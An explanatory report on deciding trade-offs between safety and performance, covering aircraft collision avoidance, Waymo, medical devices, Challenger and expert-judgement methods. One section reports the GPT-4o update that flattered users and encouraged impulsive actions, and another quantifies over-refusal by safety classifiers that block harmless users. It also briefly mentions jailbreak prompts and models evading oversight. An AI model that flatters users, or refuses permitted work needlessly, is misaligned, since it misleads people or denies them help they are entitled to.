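US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide whether a new high-risk device is safe and effective by weighing "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". The agency's nonbinding guidance on how to do this, last revised in 2019, lists the size, likelihood and duration of the benefits, the severity and frequency of the harms, the available alternatives, the uncertainty in the evidence and what patients would accept. It gives no formula for combining these factors.

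A network that misses more tumours could therefore be approved if it spared enough patients a dangerous procedure. Most AI devices reach the market by another route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

Networks are easy to retrain, and a full review of every new version would be slow. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Under FDA guidance first finalised in 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. If a new version fails a test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

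This fixes the trade-off before anyone has seen the new network. Suppose a plan requires a cancer detector to find at least 90% of cancers and clear at least 85% of healthy patients, and the current version just meets both requirements. A retrained version finds 93% and clears 84%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, it would find three more cancers and raise nine more false alarms. A doctor who would accept more than three needless biopsies to find one more cancer would prefer the new version, but it misses the plan's 85% requirement. The manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again and argue that the extra cancers found justify the extra false alarms.

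### Who decides, and what reopens the decision

| | Road vehicles | Aircraft in Europe | Medical devices in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit on risk? | The law sets a minimum in Europe; the manufacturer sets detailed criteria | The authority, for each level of severity | The manufacturer proposes criteria; the FDA judges them |
| Who accepts the residual risk? | The manufacturer, and in Europe also the approval authority | The authority that approves the design | The FDA, for devices that need its review |
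| What must the company record? | Hazards, acceptance criteria, test results and the safety argument | Requirements, data, training and verification | Benefits, harms, uncertainty, and planned changes with their tests |
| What reopens the decision? | New hazards, or field data that contradict the risk estimate | A design change, or a report of an unsafe condition | A change outside the plan, or reports of harm |

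In each case, the engineer who trains the network has no authority to accept the residual risk for the public. The engineer still has a lot of influence, because the people with that authority see only the candidates and test results the team gives them. If the team never trained a network with a higher penalty weight, an approval board can't know whether it would have performed nearly as well.

### How much the documents settle

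Under these documents, better performance can't make up for a network that fails a mandatory limit. For networks that pass, the documents mostly govern how a team argues for its choice and who reviews the argument. ALARP can also require a team that has met its limit to keep reducing the risk.

The National Academies describe choosing the limit on risk as a matter for engineers, companies, regulators and the public together. Allowing too much risk endangers people, while allowing too little can hold back useful technology. Setting an accuracy target for even a single component means weighing the cost of collecting data against the errors that remain and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the system.

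According to the same report, machine learning researchers consider a 5% error rate excellent on a well-known image test, while safety engineers are used to critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the two professions, because an error on one image isn't a failure of the whole system. Pai's aircraft alert, for example, could tolerate many missed images as long as the misses weren't clustered.

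The report's more serious criticism is that training for a low average error sacrifices accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. It concludes that current networks therefore fall short of safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy in all operating conditions. It recommends dividing those conditions into scenarios and requiring lower error rates where errors do more harm. Several teams could write these requirements independently, and a large disagreement between them would suggest that the limits on error are arbitrary.

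### Can a safety case become paperwork?

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as a form-filling exercise.

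Critics of safety cases argue that a team that has to show its system is safe will look for evidence that supports that conclusion, and that a long document can make weak evidence look thorough. AMLAS calls for many documents, and a team could fill in all of them after choosing the network it had wanted from the start.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that traditional safety cases suit systems with fixed designs and known ways of failing. Developers of large language models often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may have no correct answers to test it against, so they argue that it is no worse than an existing system that nobody certified. If another company supplies the model, an update can also change its behaviour without the knowledge of the team that wrote the safety case.

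Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on the main risks, and involving the people who operate the equipment. Lee and colleagues also defend safety cases, because writing one makes a team state its claims, its evidence and its baseline for comparison, which outsiders can then dispute. They propose that developers update the case whenever tests or monitoring produce new results, that regulators or accredited assessors check it, and that a registry keep each approved version for auditors.

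AMLAS has some protection against empty paperwork, because verifiers test the network on data the developers haven't seen, and a bad result is hard to dismiss. There is still little evidence that the method makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues cite studies that applied it to emergency braking, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment, though one of AMLAS's developers led the wildfire study. Those studies show that people can use the method, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it.

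## How have developers of deployed systems made this decision?

The standards leave most of the tradeoff between safety and performance to developers, who rarely publish how they made it. The most complete public record is for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its first version had no neural network or formal specification, but its designers still had to choose penalty weights and answer to the pilots who would use it.

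### Collision risk against needless alerts

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and a few small changes to them took nearly six years. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe how they tuned the replacement.

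ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculates in advance. The designers assign a penalty to each bad event. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has the largest penalty. Giving, strengthening or reversing an alert has a smaller one. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected total penalty in every situation. These penalties serve the same purpose as a penalty weight in training.

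*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) points out that the system would have alerted pilots too often to be useful if its designers had minimised near-collisions alone. TCAS already had this problem. More than 80% of its alerts came during normal operations, and about half came when two aircraft were passing with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. Pilots who get many such alerts may stop trusting the system.

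The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, with safety given priority. Such a rule needs no exchange rate between safety and performance if some design can meet it. The early designs were much safer than TCAS and gave fewer alerts overall, but they didn't meet the rule because they were worse in ways that pilots would notice.

| Measure, compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
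|---|---|---|
| Near-collision risk | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| Disruptive climb and descend alerts | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversed alerts | Nearly five times as many | At least 65% fewer |
| Alerts to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened alerts | Not published | 6% more |

In one simulated encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and prohibited any further reversals by making their penalty infinite. It also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advice and what the aircraft was already doing. Over fifteen months, the team went through nine rounds of changes, each time recalculating the table, simulating millions of encounters and examining individual cases by hand.

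For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, TCAS would leave 36 and the ninth version of ACAS X about 15. Roughly half of those 15 would be new near-collisions caused by ACAS X's own advice. Total alerts fell by 50% or 59% (the paper gives both figures). A later comparison in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) found a 52% reduction on recorded encounters, from 252,656 alerts to 121,267.

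The last row of the table, read literally, breaks the team's rule. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the gentlest advice that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a disruptive order and then weakens it. In the test data, TCAS weakened a climb or descend order to a level-off more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X did so 14 times. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the designers used their own judgement to trade one measure against another.

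### Asking the people who will use it

Many designs could beat TCAS, so the team still had to choose among them. Lepird gave each of twelve measures a weight, added up the weighted scores and had a computer search for penalties that gave the best total. He set the first weights by intuition. After several weeks of searching, the team showed five of the best designs to the FAA, a European air-traffic research programme, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations, and asked which they preferred.

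An expert's preference between two designs puts a limit on the exchange rate between near-collisions and alerts. Suppose that, per million encounters, one design has 60 near-collisions and 500,000 alerts, while another has 80 and 400,000. An expert who prefers the second accepts 20 more near-collisions to avoid 100,000 alerts, so they consider one near-collision less bad than 5,000 alerts. Preferring the design with fewer near-collisions in another pair would set a minimum for the rate. Lepird's algorithm searches for the weights that best explain all the choices, and allows for some of them being mistaken.

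In a small trial with two measures, Lepird first gave near-collisions 99% of the weight and alerts 1%. These weights led the search towards very safe designs that gave more alerts than an expert wanted. After the expert compared some designs, the algorithm set the weights at 51% for near-collisions and 49% for alerts.

In the full exercise, the international reviewers said measures 1 and 2 were better than they had expected. They wanted measures 3 and 4 improved, even if that made measures 1 and 2 worse, and they also wanted measure 12 improved.

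| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

Measures 3 and 4 improved by 6% and 8%, and the first two barely changed. Three measures not in this table rose by between 9% and 33%, which probably means they got worse. Lepird warns that the second search started where the first had stopped, so some of the improvement might have happened even without new weights. The programme's sponsors were satisfied with the new balance.

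Nobody outside the project can say what that balance was. Lepird left out the names of the measures to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Even with the names, readers couldn't use the weights to work out how much of one measure the project would give up to improve another, because each score also depends on a target value that he doesn't publish.

### A better rule instead of a compromise

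In the same project, one trade-off partly disappeared. Before ordering a manoeuvre, the system warns pilots that another aircraft is nearby. Too many warnings are a nuisance, but an order with less than six seconds' warning surprises pilots. When Lepird plotted the Pareto front for ACAS X, TCAS performed better than any point on it. To give as few warnings as TCAS, ACAS X would have had to risk three times as many surprise orders, and to match TCAS on surprise orders it would have had to double its warnings.

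A plot of the system's behaviour showed why pilots got no warning when two aircraft approached at the same height. ACAS X gave a warning only if it rated giving no order as dangerous and rated some order as almost as good as giving none. At equal heights, it was best to wait before choosing between a climb and a descent, so every order was rated poorly for the moment and the second condition was not met. Lepird changed the rule so that either condition was enough to trigger a warning.

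FAA experts then chose a point on the new Pareto front. In simulations based on real traffic, the chosen design gave 1,056 warnings, compared with 1,224 from TCAS, and the same 13 surprises. If the FAA had chosen from the first front, it would have weighed a loss caused by a flaw in one line of logic.

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the developers went beyond simulation and flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version. They then tried it for nine months on flights across the United States, which led to further changes. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions had to agree on the standard before authorities could approve equipment built to it.

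### When a network replaced the table

The version for unmanned aircraft needed a much larger table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction. Older aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about 2.4 megabytes. One large network worked well but ran 50 times slower than the table, so they divided the job among 45 small networks and tested these on 10 million simulated encounters.

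| Version | Near-collisions | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of small networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final set | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks gave about a million fewer alerts than the table but had 374 more near-collisions, or one more for every 2,800 alerts avoided. The researchers didn't accept that trade-off. They found that the table contained sudden jumps, which a smooth network copies badly. They took the jumps out of the training data and added them back afterwards. They also trained the networks on the advice the system would give after its final adjustments.

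The final set of networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance unless the two differed on fewer than about 115 of the 10 million encounters. The increase in reversals, which Julian and colleagues call slight, was about 44,000, much too large to be due to chance.

Compression also made the system harder to check. Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network might give absurd advice in a situation that no simulation reached. Researchers therefore wrote formal specifications, for example that the network must always alert when an intruder is close, and tried to prove that the networks met them. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers and for repair methods such as SpecRepair.

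In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing between the network's accuracy and its size. They compare the network with every entry in the table, store the entries it gets wrong, and have the aircraft check that list first. In two simplified systems, the networks got at least 97% of entries right, and the network and list together were more than ten times smaller than the table in one system and almost a thousand times smaller in the other. The method guarantees a match with the table only at the points it contains, not in the situations between them. It also treats the table as correct, although Julian's networks sometimes avoided a near-collision that the table had not.

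### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's cars use neural networks, and its Safety Board decides whether to approve a release. No single formal specification covers that decision. Avoiding harm can conflict with keeping traffic moving, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure may hit fewer people but block more traffic.

Waymo compares the harm caused by its car with that caused by human drivers in two ways. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the first. Engineers run each candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts, score it on collisions and serious injuries, and compare the results with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the conflict. The minimum score differs between groups of scenarios. For the second comparison, the company uses real and simulated events to predict the car's collisions per million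 miles at each level of severity, then compares them with an adjusted human rate.

Waymo's "impeded progress" criterion sets target rates for stops near fast roads, for cars that staff must recover and for delays to other vehicles. It also includes an estimate of how much these events add to collisions. So Waymo treats part of the lost performance as a safety risk, much as Britain's HSE does when a safety measure creates a new risk.

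The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. According to Favarò and colleagues, one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome when the evidence conflicts. A single event can decide it, however, and the company has blocked an entire deployment because of one and restricted a service already running. The board can also exclude difficult conditions from a release, so it doesn't have to trade the whole benefit against the whole risk.

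Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and Waymo (2025) says there is no industry consensus on how to show that a car is ready. Without published targets, an outsider can't tell how many blocked roads the board would accept to prevent one injury, or whether a given release passed narrowly. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and a separate reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work within the company's own process.

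Waymo later had problems with both safety and performance. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars standing at dark traffic lights. The company explained that its cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and that the blackout produced a surge of these requests. This precaution caused little disruption on an ordinary day but blocked streets when hundreds of lights failed together. Neither event proves that the board's decision was unreasonable, and outsiders can't check whether the cars had missed the targets without knowing what the targets were.

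### Harmful answers against needless refusals

A language model that refuses more harmful requests usually refuses some harmless ones too. For example, a nurse who asks about a fatal dose may need the answer to protect a patient. Developers can reduce harmful answers with a *safety classifier*, a separate network that checks requests and answers at run time and blocks those it flags as dangerous. This uses more computing power and also leads to some harmless requests being refused.

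In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported results from adding classifiers to block prompts written to get past the model's safety training. The classifiers cut the success rate of such prompts in testing from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 the company reported a redesigned system that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

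To calculate from these figures how many harmless conversations are refused for each dangerous answer prevented, we also need an estimate of how common dangerous attempts are. Suppose there are 10 in every million conversations, and they succeed as often as the test prompts did. The first system would prevent about 8 dangerous answers and refuse 3,800 harmless conversations, a ratio of about 470 to 1. If the second system prevents as many, its ratio is about 60 to 1. With one dangerous attempt in every million conversations, both ratios would be ten times higher.

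Accepting 470 needless refusals is well worthwhile if it prevents help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but it would be absurd if it only prevented mildly rude jokes. Developers who measure a single refusal rate for all subjects can't see this difference, and they may also miss that the classifier blocks the work of a particular group of users, such as toxicologists, every day.

### The GPT-4o update

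In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discouraged this, but no launch test measured how often the model did it. When OpenAI decided to launch, it had measurements of the update's performance but only testers' impressions of its sycophancy.

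OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Adding a signal can weaken the main one even if no one lowers its weight. For example, if the main signal has 80% of the total weight and a team adds a signal a quarter as large as the existing total, the main signal's share falls to 64%.

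Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on those impressions alone. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

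OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short release could reach many people in distress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the update was premature and contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

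A delay would have done little harm by comparison. The old version worked and stayed available as a fallback, and the update's known benefit was that users in a trial preferred it. The company could have asked the testers what felt wrong and built a test for it.

OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It also added tests for flattery and planned an optional early trial for some releases. The new rule gives testers' doubts more weight but sets no threshold for how strong a doubt must be to block a launch. Without one, vague objections could needlessly delay useful updates, or managers could dismiss any objection as vague, leaving the process much as it was.

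### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a separate process for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leadership, which must answer for any delay, can therefore overrule staff who ask for one.

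In August 2026 OpenAI said that this framework, largely written in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company hadn't said when its largest training run of this kind would resume. Safety measures were now delaying the company's development as well as causing its models to refuse requests.

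The August overhaul also added safe-development requirements that vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a required safety case, a review when a model moves from research to staff use, and another when it moves to public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, had covered models used only inside the company in some cases, mainly where a model might evade oversight. Reviews at each stage let the company stop before more people are exposed, as test flights did for ACAS X. A model that is safe enough for a few researchers to use on a closed system can still fail the review for release.

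### What the cases leave out

| Case | How the developer decided | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | No worse than TCAS, then weights inferred from experts' preferences | Which measure each weight applies to, and the targets |
| Waymo | Separate targets, then a board's judgement of the whole | The targets and each release's results |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Published costs and benefits, without a stated exchange rate | How many refusals it would accept to stop one dangerous answer |
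| GPT-4o update | User trials outweighed testers' doubts | The reward weights, and how strongly users preferred the update |

None of the four developers published a complete exchange rate between safety violations and performance. Lepird came closest, but he removed the labels because the numbers might embarrass his sponsor. That fear is understandable, since a newspaper could report that regulators had accepted one more near-collision for every few thousand alerts avoided, without mentioning that ignored alerts also kill people. But passengers and pedestrians can't object to the rate if it isn't published.

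When a new system is compared with the one it replaces, as ACAS X was with TCAS, anyone can check whether it is at least as good on each published measure, even if the developer keeps secret how it weighed those measures against each other. The comparison requires an old system that people already accept. It would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o only if someone had thought to measure flattery in both the old and new versions.

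## How reliable is engineering judgement, and what improves it?

*Engineering judgement* is a qualified person's reasoned decision when rules and data do not settle a question. Waymo's board, the reviewers of ACAS X and OpenAI's testers all had to use it because no formula could produce the conclusions they needed. People judge some kinds of question much better than others, and a team can organise its decisions to account for this.

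### What judgement adds

A test can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for. The National Academies describe a network that learned to tell bears from dogs by detecting snow in the background. It would score well on any test set in which the bears also stood in snow. Someone has to look at the pictures and ask whether the network would still work without the snow.

Software that flags unfamiliar inputs can't fully replace that person. According to the same report, a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not detect that an object is new if the object differs in other features. A doctor who has worked in both a university hospital and a rural one may be able to predict that a network trained at the first will perform poorly at the second, before anyone has collected the data to prove it.

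Engineers also need judgement to decide whether a cost model fits the case. In the weld study, the cheapest inspection method depended partly on how many unrepaired defects lead to a failure. More tests of the network wouldn't determine that number, but an engineer who knows the loads on the pipes might.

These examples all depend on knowing how something works. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several fields and concluded that expert judgements of risk plausibly deserve extra weight only where the expert understands the causes at work. An engineer who says that cold rubber seals a gap more slowly understands the cause, but has much less to go on when estimating that a seal will fail once in 100,000 flights. People learn to estimate well by finding out when they were wrong, and nobody gets that feedback on events so rare. Rae and Alexander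 regard such an estimate as, in practice, an endorsement of the design.

Even regular feedback may give experts only a small advantage. In one experiment, insurance underwriters, who regularly saw death rates in their work, judged those rates only slightly better than members of the public did.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had leaked hot gas because its rubber O-ring seals didn't work properly in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about a teleconference held the night before the launch.

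Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the recommendation. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the company's advice.

The engineers had limited data. Soot had leaked past the seals on the 53°F flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the parts, said the leak on the colder flight was much worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

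Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the company's recommendation and supported the launch.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. There was too little data for either side to prove its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

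Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. He pointed to tests in which an O-ring still sealed with a large piece cut out of it. The Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

The engineers' doubts also didn't reach the people who approved the launch. Four senior officials, including the launch director, said they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The most senior of them also hadn't known that damage to the seals had led to a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, or that the booster project manager had waived it for six flights in a row.

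### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked how likely a shuttle was to be lost. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported estimates from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

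The engineers didn't all agree with each other, though. These are the estimates Feynman collected for a failure of the main engines:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were more than 30 times as optimistic as Marshall's, so technical training alone didn't protect people from overconfidence.

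Before Challenger's last flight, the record could hardly distinguish between the estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 for the risk of losing the whole shuttle on a flight. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, which would happen 79% of the time even if the risk was 1 in 100. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8. After the loss on the 25th flight, the record favoured 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by a factor of nearly 800. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

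Feynman also described how NASA relaxed its safety criteria after seeing results. Engine turbine blades were originally certified for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice that long without failure. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, although two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. They later argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A team does much the same if it sees which rules its network breaks and then decides that those cases don't count as violations.

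### How damage became normal

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. On that view, managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell their superiors.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* examines the conclusions of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book *The Challenger Launch Decision* appeared in 1996. Vaughan argued that the managers hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to think the margin was still adequate, and flew again. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

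Some of the testimony supports Vaughan's account. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal weather, despite the erosion. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, found that the booster project hadn't classed erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly tracking system never picked it up. If Vaughan is right, replacing a few managers wouldn't have been enough. Someone would also have had to keep comparing the seals with the original design, which allowed no erosion.

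Challenger is a single accident, and people study it because it ended badly, so it can't show how often managers overrule engineers and turn out to be right. It is also an imperfect guide to neural networks, because engineers know why rubber stiffens in the cold but often have no comparable theory of when a network will fail. Their warnings about a network may therefore be less reliable. But they can usually test it on thousands of new cases before release, so they and their managers have less reason to settle disagreements by seniority.

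### How well experts know their own limits

An expert is *well calibrated* if the truth falls inside their 90% ranges 90% of the time. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts, who answered questions from their own fields. For each question, the expert gave a low, middle and high value. The truth was supposed to have a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one, but both happened more often than that.

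The researchers published every result for one of the 49 studies, in which 20 experts each answered 16 questions about ice sheets. The experts' ranges missed the truth in at least 128 of the 320 answers, or 40%, instead of the expected 10%. One expert missed once and another missed 12 times.

The experts also tended to make the same mistakes. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell relative to the experts' estimates, while differences between the experts' averages explained only about 2%. When most experts estimate too high on the same question, asking more experts like them won't correct the error.

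If engineers are similarly overconfident, a team should be wary of a narrow range when estimating a quantity such as the share of a robot's violations that injure someone. It could check whether a much wider range would change its decision.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers:

1. An analyst writes about ten calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
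2. Each expert gives low, middle and high values for these questions and for the ones that the study is really about.
3. The analyst scores each expert's *statistical accuracy*, which measures how well their ranges match the known answers.
4. The analyst also scores how informative the ranges are. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The two scores are multiplied to give the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a threshold get no weight.
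6. The analyst averages the remaining experts' probability distributions, using these weights.

For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the observed ones and n for the number of questions, the mismatch is

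2n × sum of s × ln(s / p)

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. An expert whose ten answers fall into the four bands as 1, 4, 5 and 0 scores 0.68. An overconfident expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.0018, almost 400 times lower. Narrower ranges can't make up for that gap, because informativeness varies much less between experts.

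Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally. Performance weights did better in 32 of 33 studies when they were set and tested on the same questions. Because that test favours performance weights, Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over all the ways to divide the questions. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

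Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, including those 33. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49. Performance weights had a lower average accuracy score on new questions (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights), but they did better overall because their ranges were more informative. An engineer who mainly fears underestimating a danger might still prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

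### The dispute over the tests

Other researchers have found weaker evidence for the method. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

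Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so performance weighting does badly whichever result is removed.

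Their own test also has a weakness, because with ten questions it leaves only two for checking each set of weights. Cooke, who invented the method, helped write both validation studies, although other researchers wrote the first version of the testing code.

A deeper objection is that people who do well on the calibration questions may not do well on the questions that matter. Rae and Alexander report Bolger and Rowe's argument that calibration questions mostly test skill at expressing probabilities, so a less knowledgeable person could outscore a specialist. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration won't carry over. Studies rarely check experts' answers to the questions that matter, because they use experts when the truth is hard to observe. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion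 in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, write that people generally agree that structured group methods reduce bias, but still disagree about how best to collect and combine the answers.

Much of the benefit may come from a simpler step, which is to ask experts for ranges and combine them. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Using ranges therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and weighting the experts by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, while both ways of combining their full ranges came close to the true number, 200.

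Rae and Alexander recommend asking for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they think of. They also recommend practice questions with feedback, and discussions in which experts share their reasons and can then revise their estimates. They found no evidence that complicated ways of combining the estimates, such as running them through a neural network, work better than simple ones.

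A team developing a neural network can easily produce calibration questions for its engineers. Before each test, it could ask them to predict a range for the violation rate at night or the drop in accuracy at a new hospital. After a few releases, it would know whose ranges to trust on such questions. That record would be less useful for judging their predictions of rare injuries.

### How people choose between models

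Little research has examined how machine-learning practitioners make this kind of choice, and the closest study concerns fairness instead of safety. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 practitioners which of three networks they would use to flag toxic comments on a social media platform. They first chose using only accuracy figures. They then saw how well each network handled comments that mentioned particular groups, and whether its answer changed when, for example, "gay" replaced "young", and they chose again after each new set of information. The measurements affected which networks they considered fair.

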